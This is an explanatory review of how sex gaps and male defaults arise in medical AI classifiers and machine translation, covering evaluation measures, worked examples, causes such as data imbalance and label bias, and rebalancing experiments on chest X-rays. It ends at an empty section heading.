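# Male defaults and sex gaps in medical AI and machine translation: how they arise and how to measure them

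## What a male default is and which measures reveal one

A male default is treating men, or the masculine form of a word, as the standard case when nothing in the input points to a man. The term is used in research on medical AI and machine translation. Medical AI uses a scan, a blood test or a written description to estimate whether a patient has a disease or how urgently they need care. Machine translation often has to produce a masculine or feminine word where the original has neither. Researchers in both fields compare results for women and men. Many find that women fare worse, but some find no difference or that men fare worse.

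In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt published models that predict liver disease and scored each one separately by sex. They used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public dataset of test results from 441 men and 142 women. With logistic regression, the rate of missed disease was 24 percentage points higher for women than for men. The gap was 21 points with a random forest and less than 3 with a support vector machine. All four types of model they tried gave more false alarms for men than for women. The sample is small, though, because each test used 30% of the data, including about 28 women with liver disease. A 24-point gap is therefore about seven women. Straw and Wu averaged 100 runs, but every run drew on the same 142 women.

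*What the Harm?* (2024), a study of people correcting Google Translate's output, includes the sentence "The doctor and some of the patients had signed off to purchase it." The doctor could be a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation has to use either "el doctor" for a man or "la doctora" for a woman. Professional translators in the study corrected the Spanish output for 250 sentences of this sort, once so that the people were women and once so that they were men. The feminine versions needed changes in 242 of the 250 sentences and the masculine versions in 93. Some of those changes fixed faults unrelated to gender, but the difference is hard to explain unless the output was mostly masculine to begin with.

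### More errors for women, or a man by assumption

Sex is the biological category recorded for a patient, while gender is the social category and, in grammar, a class of word forms. Datasets do not always distinguish the two. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) use "gender" because their X-ray dataset does, but add that "sex" could be more accurate for images that show anatomy.

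A sex gap is a difference between women and men in how well a system performs on a stated measure. It can favor either sex. In *Sex-specific differences in physiological parameters related to SARS-CoV-2 infections*, an algorithm for detecting COVID-19 identified 53% of infected days in women and 27% in men. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* compared AI measurements of the heart with clinicians' measurements. The size of the error did not differ significantly between the sexes for five of seven measurements. Of the other two, one had larger errors in men and one in women.

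A sex gap can exist without a male default. The liver models received each patient's sex as an input, so they did not need a default for it, yet they still missed more disease in women. There may well be a male default in the data or in medical practice, and Straw and Wu argue that medical knowledge has centred on the male body. But the models' error rates show only that they did worse for women on one measure in one dataset.

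A system can also have a total male default and an error rate of zero. When an English sentence doesn't specify a doctor's gender, "el doctor" and "la doctora" are both correct Spanish translations, so a system that writes "el doctor" every time makes no errors.

A tester can find out whether a system makes more errors for women by giving it cases with known right answers and counting the errors separately for each sex. Testing whether the system assumes an unspecified person is a man requires different inputs, which don't indicate the person's sex, so that the tester can check whether the output treats the person as a man.

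A swap test is another way to check systems that read text about patients. The tester gives the system the same text twice, changing only the person's sex, and compares the two outputs. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (Khan and Paasche-Orlow, 2026) used four written cases to test three symptom checkers, which are programs that suggest possible diagnoses to the public. The output differed by sex on all three. Some of the differences may be medically sound, since many diseases are more common in one sex. A swap test alone detects sensitivity to sex, not a male default. To detect a male default, the tester needs a third version of the text that leaves out the person's sex. If the output for this version repeatedly matches the man's and not the woman's, the system has treated the unspecified patient as a man.

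### Four measures for a medical classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". Most medical classifiers give each patient a score and flag the patient if the score reaches a cut-off chosen by a person, called the decision threshold. The table below gives scores for sixteen invented patients, eight men and eight women, with a threshold of 0.60 for everyone.

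| | Scores of the four with the disease | Scores of the four without it | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 15 of 16 pairs (0.94) |
| Women | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 15 of 16 pairs (0.94) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Here it flags three of the four sick men and two of the four sick women. Many papers report the complement, the false negative rate, which is the share of sick people the system misses: 25% of the men and 50% of the women. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the system flags anyway. One healthy man scores exactly 0.60 and gets a false alarm; no healthy woman does. (Specificity, another common term, is 100% minus the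 false positive rate.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random case with the disease scores higher than a random case without it. Four sick and four healthy men form 16 possible pairs, and the sick man scores higher in all but one, where he has 0.45 and the healthy man has 0.60. The men's AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. A perfect ranking would give 1.0, and random scores would give about 0.5. The women's AUROC is the same as the men's because each woman's score is 0.15 below the corresponding man's, and subtracting a constant does not change the order.

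Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is also the same for both sexes, at six of eight. An evaluation that used only AUROC and accuracy would therefore show no sex gap in this clinic, even though a sick woman is twice as likely as a sick man to go undiagnosed. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 would give them the same error rates as the men.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested chest X-ray models on five datasets. In four of the five, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between women and men. In the fifth, 8 of 54 models did, and seven of those eight had a higher AUROC for women in detecting an enlarged heart. But false positive rates differed significantly by sex in 93 of 117 models on one hospital's images, 55 of 117 on another's,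 and none of 54 on a third's. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance, and their test could have missed small gaps in AUROC.

If a model ranks patients equally well for both sexes, a hospital can correct a gap in missed cases by changing the threshold and leave the model alone. *Development of a Non-Invasive Machine-Learned Point-of-Care Rule-Out Test for Coronary Artery Disease* describes a test that uses a different threshold for each sex. To catch 90% of cases, it needed a threshold of 0.482 for women and 0.361 for men. If its developers had applied the women's threshold to everyone, the test would have missed more disease in men. In the liver data, a new threshold would not have been enough. AUROC was 3 to 7 points lower for women in three of the four model types, so part of the problem was the ranking. A lower threshold for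 women would have reduced missed cases but increased false alarms. Accuracy did not reveal this problem for logistic regression, where it was almost 3 points higher for women.

A model with a good AUROC can also miss many cases. The model in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure* (2025), which analyzes chest CT scans, had an AUROC of 0.87. At the chosen threshold, it missed 53% of the women with heart failure and 46% of the men, and it falsely flagged 3% of the healthy women and 6% of the healthy men. The paper describes the sex difference as only a possible trend, which seems right because the test had 62 missed cases in all.

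*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* found mostly modest differences between the sexes for the recent general-purpose models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's sensitivity for an enlarged heart was about the same for both sexes, but its false positive rate was roughly 60% for women and 51% for men.

Two conventions in these papers can confuse readers. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) subtracts the women's score from the men's, so a negative difference in the false negative rate means that the model missed cases at a higher rate in women. Also, some X-ray models predict the label "no finding". A false positive is then a sick patient whom the model classed as healthy, which *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language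 foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts as underdiagnosis.

### Grammatical gender and the masculine generic

In a language with grammatical gender, nouns belong to classes such as masculine and feminine, and the words around them have to agree. Basque has no such classes. One short sentence is enough to show the difference:

| Language | The doctor is a man | The doctor is a woman |
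|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor is tired. | The doctor is tired. |
| Spanish | El doctor está cansado. | La doctora está cansada. |
| Basque | Medikua nekatuta dago. | Medikua nekatuta dago. |

Spanish marks the doctor's gender three times, in the article, the noun and the adjective. English does not mark it here, although a later "he" or "she" would. Basque would not mark it even then, because its pronouns are gender-neutral. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) point out that a Basque speaker can still convey gender with a word such as "emakume" (woman). They tested translation systems, including Google Translate and two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Basque sentences about people in various occupations. The systems systematically favored masculine forms in their translations.

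*ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking up gender in translations, notes that an ambiguous source sentence, one that gives no information about a person's gender, compels the system to "make a choice". Both models it examined mostly chose the masculine. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) call the resulting split between masculine and feminine forms the system's prior bias. To measure it, they took English sentences about people in various jobs, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and had three models translate the result into Italian. Where their software could detect a gender, between 75% and 86% of the forms were masculine. These were small open models, well behind the best current ones, so the figures are more useful as an example of the measure than as evidence of how the best systems perform.

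When a sentence states a person's gender, a masculine translation can be plainly wrong. In an example from *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025), Google Translate rendered the German "die Managerin", a female manager, as the masculine "el gerente" in Spanish. Errors can also favour the feminine. Manna and colleagues show ChatGPT translating "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante", even though the English text calls the housekeeper "he". Here an occupational stereotype works against the male default, so a test that combines the two effects can understate both.

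The masculine generic complicates the ambiguous case. It is the convention of using a masculine form for a person of unknown gender or for a mixed group. "Los pacientes" can mean male patients or patients in general. Murillo and colleagues examined 363 Spanish sentences that refer to people with gendered words and found that about 60% used a masculine form in this neutral way. English also has a masculine generic, mostly in formal prose. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) gives the example of a rule that a judge must certify that "he" has familiarised "himself" with something, which leaves it unclear whether the judge is a man.

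The convention also affects the test sets. For the sentence about the doctor, the dataset behind *What the Harm?* supplied one reference translation with "la doctora" and one with "el doctor", but left "algunos de los pacientes" (some of the patients) masculine in both. A linguist corrected such lapses in 15 of the 250 Spanish sentences and 40 of the 250 Italian ones. A masculine form in the output may therefore reflect either an assumption that the person is a man or ordinary Spanish usage. Counting forms can show how lopsided the output is, but cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whether the imbalance is a fault depends partly on whether readers take "el doctor" to be a man.

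### Worse service and misdescription

A missed diagnosis harms a woman through worse service, because she leaves without treatment she needs. False alarms are the same type of harm because they lead to unnecessary examinations, and in the liver data they affected men more. Calling a woman doctor "el doctor" harms her by misdescribing her, and when repeated often enough, it makes women in the profession less visible. The research literature distinguishes allocational harm, which concerns who gets resources, from representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed.

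Evidence of harm from medical AI is comparatively direct, because a missed case of liver disease is itself a failure of care. Evidence of harm from machine translation usually depends on how the wording affects readers. Kappl cites research in which children felt more confident about pursuing untypical careers after hearing both the masculine and the feminine job title instead of the masculine alone. People chose those job titles, so the finding makes harm from machine translation plausible but doesn't measure it.

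A single mistranslation can do both kinds of damage. If a woman puts her biography through a translation system and it comes back in the masculine, the system has misdescribed her. She also has to spend time correcting the text or pay someone to do it, which a man with the same biography would often not need to do.

Each of the questions about women, men and these systems has a test that suits it:

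| Question | Test | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Does a medical classifier make more errors for women? | Error rates by sex | Sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in use, with AUROC alongside |
| Does a shortage of women in the training data cause the gap? | Controlled training experiment | Models that differ only in their share of female patients |
| Does a patient's sex change the system's answer? | Swap test | Outputs for two texts that are identical except for the person's sex |
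| Does a translation keep a gender that the sentence states? | Test set with right answers | Accuracy for women and for men |
| Which gender does a translation give a person when the sentence states none? | Test set of ambiguous sentences | Shares of masculine and feminine forms (prior bias) |

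## How women come to be served less well by medical AI

The liver models that Straw and Wu rebuilt missed more disease in women than in men, but the error rates do not show why. Researchers have proposed at least seven causes for gaps of this kind. Some arise long before anyone trains a model, when trials recruit patients or doctors decide whom to test. Several causes can operate at once, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, adding women to a dataset does not help if their illnesses are missing from their records. The table lists the causes in the order in which developers build a system.

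| Cause | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|
| Too few women in trials and datasets | The gap shrinks when developers retrain the model with more women |
| Records that reflect unequal care | The model recommends a treatment less often for women with the same need, as doctors did in the past |
| Diagnoses missed in women and so recorded as health | Independent testing finds more illness in women than their records show |
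| Cut-offs and symptom lists that fit men better | Sick women often fall just below the cut-off or lack the listed symptoms |
| Anatomical differences in images | The gap looks the same at every hospital and shrinks when researchers crop out the anatomy in question |
| Models that infer sex and use it as a shortcut | The gap changes at a hospital where the link between sex and disease is different |
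| Medical text that repeats stereotypes | In a swap test, the answer changes in a way that real disease rates do not justify |

### Too few women in trials and datasets

Medical researchers historically excluded women, collected data from men and applied the results to both sexes, according to *Sex Inequalities in Medical Research* (Merone, Tsey and colleagues, 2022). Studies excluded pregnant women and women of child-bearing age for decades, according to *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). The US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, did not require the trials it sponsored to include women until 1994, according to *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025).

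A shortage of women in the training data matters because training reduces a model's total error over all its examples. Men make up three-quarters of the liver dataset, so a rule that works for men but misjudges women adds relatively little to that total. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn signs of disease that appear mainly in women.

Some datasets are less lopsided. In the six public chest X-ray collections used by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, women's share ranges from 40.7% to 50.4%. Such a mild imbalance is a weak explanation for a large gap. Retraining experiments directly test whether imbalance in the training data is the cause. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) found that some models trained only on women still did worse on women.

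Outsiders often cannot check the balance of men and women in the training data. Otokiti, Shih and Williams reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 31% gave no gender breakdown of the training data. The figure was 23% for models from the United States. Products on the market are no more transparent. Fewer than a third of the clinical studies examined in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* included sex-specific data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US regulator cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 60 reported an assessment of bias, and 49 of those assessments covered sex.

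### Records that reflect unequal care

A model that predicts which patients need a procedure often learns from records of who had one. If doctors treated equally sick women and men differently, the model will learn that difference.

Differences in treatment between women and men are common. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of patient care published between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 38 were retrospective case series, which look back through existing medical records, and 33 of them (87%) found a statistically significant difference between the treatment of women and men. Older or sicker patients may need different treatment, so 29 of the case series used multivariate analysis, which adjusts for characteristics such as age and other illnesses. A difference remained in 25 of those 29 (86%), so the result was not due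 to the studies that didn't adjust for these characteristics.

Several of the largest differences concern the heart. In two studies, a woman's odds of having a blocked heart artery reopened were 0.69 and 0.60 times a man's after adjustment. In another study, the adjusted odds ratio for liver transplants was 0.78.

The count of 33 includes differences in both directions, though, so not all of them mean worse care for women. Women with dementia had higher odds than men of receiving drugs for it (adjusted odds ratio 1.71). A study of waiting times for sixteen conditions in Chile found no significant difference in nine, longer waits for women in five, and longer waits for men in two.

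Patients' wishes also affect which treatments they receive. In a study of Parkinson's disease, women's odds of being referred for deep brain stimulation, a surgical treatment, were about half of men's. Once referred, women and men were about equally likely to have the operation, and when women did not have it, the reason was more often their own preference. Records of operations alone would not show whether a woman had declined surgery or her doctor had never mentioned it.

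The illness may also differ between women and men. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, analyzed a trial at ten Scottish hospitals. In the trial's second phase, 15% of women and 34% of men with damaged heart muscle had a procedure to restore blood flow. Part of that gap is reasonable, because a larger share of the women had damage from causes other than a blocked artery. But among patients with a type 1 heart attack, the classic kind that starts with a ruptured plaque in an artery, the figures were 35% and 57%. This looks more like undertreatment, although the women with heart damage were older on average and may have had other reasons to avoid a procedure.

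Veenhuizen and O'Malley conclude that it is often unclear from the evidence whether a difference disadvantages either sex. Their search terms included "gender bias" and "sex disparities", which probably favored studies that reported a difference, and 26 of the 41 studies came from the United States. The studies concern care given by people, so they show what is in the records but not what any particular model learned from them. To find out, a tester would have to compare the model's recommendations for women and men with the same clinical need, then check whether the patients it passed over did worse. If the tester instead scored the recommendations against past decisions, a model that copied those decisions would score well.

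### Missed diagnoses that count as health

A classifier learns from labels, the answers attached to its training cases. For a disease, the label is often the diagnosis in the patient's record, so a woman whose disease was never diagnosed is labeled as healthy.

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that restricts breathing, is one example. *Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection* (2024) cites research in which missed diagnoses of COPD were 30% more common in women than in men. Women with respiratory illnesses were also about 16% more likely to go without the breathing tests that doctors use to diagnose these illnesses. If a woman never takes the test, her record has no positive result for a model to learn from.

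An invented example shows the consequences for testing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have a disease, but doctors have recorded it in only 50 of those 100. One model flags exactly those 50 women, and another flags all 100 who are ill.

| | Sensitivity on the records | False positive rate on the records | True sensitivity | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that flags the 50 recorded cases | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
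| Model that flags all 100 sick women | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 950 (5.3%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |

Judged against the records, the first model looks perfect and the second looks slightly worse, because its 50 correct extra diagnoses count as false alarms. A developer who relied on this comparison would choose the first model, which misses half the sick women.

Comparing women with men would not expose the problem. If doctors had recorded all 100 cases among 1,000 men and the first model flagged every one, its sensitivity measured against the records would be 100% for both sexes, even though the true gap would be 50 percentage points. A larger sample from the same hospital would have the same omission, so the tester needs another source of diagnoses. The tester could give everyone in a sample the definitive test, whether or not a doctor suspected the disease, or re-examine the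 women whom the model flagged but the records list as healthy.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment in which researchers simulated missed diagnoses by relabeling a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy in medical image datasets. In the comparisons by sex, that group was women. The researchers trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels. The effect on accuracy depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart from the image. Where a classifier trained to identify the group had an AUROC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, accuracy tended to fall more for the mislabeled group. Classifiers could identify sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.98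 and 0.99 in two datasets, but only poorly from photographs of the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.64.

Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and after the relabeling, images with unmistakable signs of disease are labeled "ill" for 100% of the men and 75% of the women. A model that cannot distinguish the sexes learns the average and gives all of these images a score of 0.875, while a model that can distinguish them learns to give men 1.00 and women 0.75. At a decision threshold of 0.80, the first model flags all of these patients, while the second flags only the men.

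The relabeling was random, but real missed diagnoses probably are not. Doctors are more likely to overlook mild or unusual cases, so a model may learn to classify those cases as healthy.

### Cut-offs and symptom lists

Sometimes the rule for deciding who is ill is at fault. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Laboratories usually treat a result as abnormal if it is above the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of healthy people do not exceed. Healthy women have less troponin than healthy men. For the test in the Scottish trial, the 99th percentile was 16 nanograms per liter in women, 34 in men and 26 for both sexes together.

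The shared limit is based on women and men together, but it still fails women more often. A woman with a level of 20 would count as normal under the shared limit but abnormal under the limit for women. A man with a level of 30 would get a false alarm, because his level is above the shared limit but normal for men. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), an international standard from the main cardiology societies, says separate limits are necessary to avoid under-recognizing heart attacks in women.

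The trial included 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition. The hospitals began with an older test and a single limit of 40 or 50 for both sexes, then switched to a more sensitive test with separate limits for women and men. The new approach identified heart damage in 1,771 patients whom the old one had missed, 1,470 of them women. Diagnoses of type 1 heart attack rose from 1,609 to 2,010 in women and from 2,904 to 3,018 in men. A model trained on the old diagnoses would therefore have had the wrong label for a fifth of the women with type 1 heart attacks and about 4% of the men. The hospitals changed the test and the limits together, so the separate limits account for only part of the increase.

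Better diagnosis did not lead to better health in this trial. Before the change, 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% afterwards. The difference was not significant after adjustment. Lee and colleagues point out that women still received about half as many treatments as men, so correcting a diagnosis may achieve little if care stays the same.

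A shared cut-off can also work well for a different purpose, deciding who can safely go home from the emergency department, which uses a very low troponin level. The American College of Cardiology's *Uniform or Sex-Specific Troponin Thresholds to Rule Out MI* (2024) summarizes a study of 16,792 patients, 46% of them women, in which doctors used a limit of 5 for everyone. According to MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024), this shared limit was safe and effective in both sexes.

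The evidence on symptom lists is weaker than the evidence on troponin. Chest pain was the presenting symptom for most patients with heart damage in the Scottish trial, including 66% of the women and 74% of the men. A triage program that required chest pain would miss 34% of these women and 26% of these men. The true gap could be larger, because the trial included only patients whom a clinician already suspected of having a heart problem.

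Symptom-based scores can work well for women. The HEART score combines a patient's history with an electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay*, a modified version detected 100% of heart attacks in women and 89.7% in men, although this was a subgroup analysis.

### Anatomy, and the chest drains that looked like anatomy

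Women's chest X-rays can be harder to read because the shadow of the breast may hide a patch of diseased lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this affects human radiologists too. The shadow seemed a natural explanation for the sex gaps in X-ray models.

Weng and colleagues tested whether breasts cause the gap, using two large public chest X-ray datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They cropped the lower two-fifths off every image, which removed the breasts, then retrained and retested the models. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH images and better on women in CheXpert, whatever the share of women in training. Female anatomy is much the same in both datasets, so it cannot easily account for opposite results.

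*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found a better explanation by grouping similar images and examining the groups on which the models did worst. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. The models had learned to use the drain as a sign of the condition. Their scores for pneumothorax were higher whenever a drain was present, even in patients without the condition.

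In the NIH images of patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, which made the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, the difference was among patients without pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The drains made these healthy lungs look diseased, more often in men. These figures fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues found.

Olesen and colleagues then tested the CheXpert models on a set of images with drains equally common in both sexes. The gap was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that it vanished, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels. Still, cropping out the breasts left the gap in place, while balancing the drains largely removed it, so drains are the better-supported cause of the gap for pneumothorax. Relying on drains is also a problem for patients of both sexes, because it makes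 a model good at finding people who have already been treated.

### Sex as a shortcut

A model can use a patient's sex the way these models used drains. Suppose a disease is more common in men than in women at the hospital that supplied the training data. A model that recognizes sex from an X-ray could give women slightly lower scores than men whose images show the same signs. This might improve its overall accuracy at that hospital but cause it to miss more sick women.

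To measure how much information about sex their X-ray models contained, Yang and colleagues froze the part of each model that processes the image and trained a new output layer to predict sex from it. They then compared how well this layer predicted sex with the model's sex gap in missed disease. For pneumothorax, models that contained more information about sex tended to have larger gaps (correlation 0.59). This is only suggestive because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may contain information about sex without using it to make a diagnosis.

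A model that performs equally well for women and men at one hospital can do worse for women at another. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset to identify X-rays with no disease. On Stanford patients, the rate at which it wrongly classed sick people as healthy was almost identical for women and men. On patients from Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The model may have relied on a shortcut that worked at Stanford and failed in Boston, but other differences between the hospitals, such as how they label their images, could also explain the gap.

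Removing all information about sex can help when the link between sex and disease was peculiar to the training data, but it is not a general solution. Jones and Glocker prove that if a model would otherwise use this information, removing it must reduce the model's predictive power when the new patients resemble the training patients.

### Medical text that repeats stereotypes

Large language models learn from text, including medical literature. If that literature attributes women's symptoms to anxiety or treats them as less urgent than men's, the models may do the same. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other causes.

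*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a language model that assessed the same symptoms differently by sex. For young women, it favored a diagnosis of idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mostly affects young women, and it treated their cases as less urgent than men's. The difference disappeared at age 65. The paper suggests that the bias comes from the medical literature used in training. However, the age pattern matches the disease's real distribution, so the model may have learned an accurate statistic but misjudged the urgency. The condition can cause permanent vision loss and needs prompt assessment in any patient.

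Older models do not consistently show a male default. *CLIMB* (2024) tested whether language models associate diagnoses that occur in only one sex with the correct sex. A small model from Mistral scored 0.13 out of 1 on female-only diagnoses and 0.81 on male-only ones, as a male default would predict. Meta's LLaMA2 Chat 13B showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.94 on female-only diagnoses and 0.14 on male-only ones. *CLIMB* suggests that the models' preferences were mostly slight and that the models struggled to recognize the diagnoses as sex-specific. To establish that stereotyped training text causes such preferences, researchers would need to change the text, retrain the model and see whether its answers change.

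High failure rates on questions about women's health do not show that medical AI serves women less well than men. Gruber and colleagues gave 96 such questions to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the models failed about 60% of the time on average. But experts had originally asked 345 questions, and the benchmark kept only ones that a model had already answered incorrectly. In that original round, 72% of the answers were correct. The benchmark also has no matching questions about men, so its failure rate does not measure a sex gap.

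## Testing whether unbalanced training data causes the gap

A shortage of women in the training data is the easiest of these causes to test, because researchers can create one deliberately. They train the same model several times, changing only the share of women in the data, and compare how well it performs for women each time. On chest X-rays, a severe shortage makes models perform worse for women, but equal numbers do not reliably close the gap between women and men. In experiments on Alzheimer's disease and skin cancer, the share of women had little effect on which sex the model performed better for.

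### How the experiment works

Suppose a research team wants to detect one disease on chest X-rays. It builds five training sets of 10,000 images, each with 1,000 cases of the disease, and varies the share of women from none to all. It trains a model on each set, tests all five models on the same new patients, and calculates AUROC separately for women and men. The figures in this table are invented.

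| Share of women in training | Women's images (with the disease) | Men's images (with the disease) | AUROC for women | AUROC for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 (1,000) | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 2,500 (250) | 7,500 (750) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 5,000 (500) | 5,000 (500) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 7,500 (750) | 2,500 (250) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 10,000 (1,000) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The team keeps the number of images the same because a larger training set usually produces a better model. If the men-only set were larger than the women-only set, the model trained on it could do better because of the set's size. The number of cases also matters. If 15% of the men and 5% of the women were ill, replacing men with women would leave the model with fewer examples of the disease. The model could also learn to treat being male as a sign of illness.

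One random draw might put the hardest cases among the women in the test set, so the team repeats the whole procedure with new draws.

The women's column shows that women benefit from having more women in the training data, since their AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.79 when their share goes from 25% to 50%. The sex gap, which is the difference between the two AUROC columns, falls from 9 points to 6, so balancing the data removes a third of the gap and something else must explain the rest. Training only on women eliminates the gap, but mainly because the model becomes worse for men, and a developer who looked only at the gap would choose that model.

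Because the total is fixed, every added woman replaces a man. A hospital that collected more data from women would normally keep its data from men, so the experiment probably overstates what men would lose.

### Severe imbalance in chest X-rays

Larrazabal and colleagues ran the experiment that later studies of this kind build on. They used the NIH collection, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and CheXpert, with 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. Their main model was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns which visual patterns to use. It scored each image for each of 14 chest conditions. They repeated the work with two other networks to check that the results did not depend on one design.

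For each experiment, they drew a random split of the data, with 48,568 images for NIH or 27,147 for CheXpert, and gave women and men the same number of cases of each disease. They trained one model on men only and another on women only, then tested both models on each sex. They repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also trained models on mixed groups. For pneumothorax and atelectasis (a collapse of part or all of a lung), they reported results for training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women.

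Models consistently did worse on whichever sex was missing from the training data, and the same tendency appeared in both datasets and all three networks. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, average AUROC for that sex across all the diseases was also significantly lower than with balanced training.

Models trained on a balanced set did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, with no significant difference. Since the balanced set had half as many women as the women-only set, the models must have learned from images of men much of what they needed to diagnose women. A developer therefore does not have to choose between a good model for women and a good model for men.

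All 20 splits came from the same pool of patients, so they are not independent experiments, and the significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. Larrazabal and colleagues measured only AUROC, which does not show how many more sick women a model would miss at the decision threshold used in practice.

The experiment shows what severe imbalance can do to a model, but it does not show that imbalance harmed women in models trained on the NIH collection as it stands. Women supplied 43.5% of the NIH images, a share much closer to that of the balanced training sets than to that of the sets with 25% women. Larrazabal and colleagues urged regulators to include explicit recommendations on gender balance, which makes sense for badly skewed datasets. They also noted that the US guidance on computer-aided diagnosis did not list sex or gender among the things developers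 should report about their sample.

### Gaps that remain after balancing

The significance tests in that study compared results for women across models that were trained differently. Weng and colleagues used the same two datasets to compare women with men. They trained separate models for each disease on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% women, with ten splits.

If imbalance were the only cause of the gap, models would always perform better on the sex with more training images. They would do worse on women than on men when trained only on men, and better on women when trained only on women. Weng and colleagues looked for this reversal in the six diseases that both datasets include, and in most cases did not find it. For some diseases, models did better on one sex whatever the mix. The share of women in the training data still affected the gap, strongly for some diseases, but did not account for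 all of it.

The clearest case is pneumothorax, where the gap reversed between the two datasets. Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of women and men from one dataset and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on. Because the gap appeared even in models trained without NIH data, its cause must lie at least partly in the NIH test images or their labels. The uneven distribution of chest drains that Olesen and colleagues found is a good candidate, because a model trained at one hospital to use drains as a sign of pneumothorax would still use them at another.

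The two teams also selected images differently, and anyone repeating the experiment has to decide how to select them. Some patients have one X-ray in the NIH dataset and one has 184. A few patients with very long records can dominate the training, so Weng and colleagues took one image per patient. Where possible, they picked an image with a disease label, because they distrusted the label "no finding". Software had produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and it could misread "no change from previous" as a healthy result. AUROC was considerably higher with this rule than with a random image from each patient, which Weng and colleagues took as evidence of widespread labeling errors, especially in NIH.

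They also let disease rates differ between women and men, as in the original data, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues made the rates equal. Equal rates better isolate the effect of the training mix, while realistic rates give a better idea of how a model would behave in a hospital, although the model may then be using the patient's sex as a clue.

### Brain scans and photographs of skin

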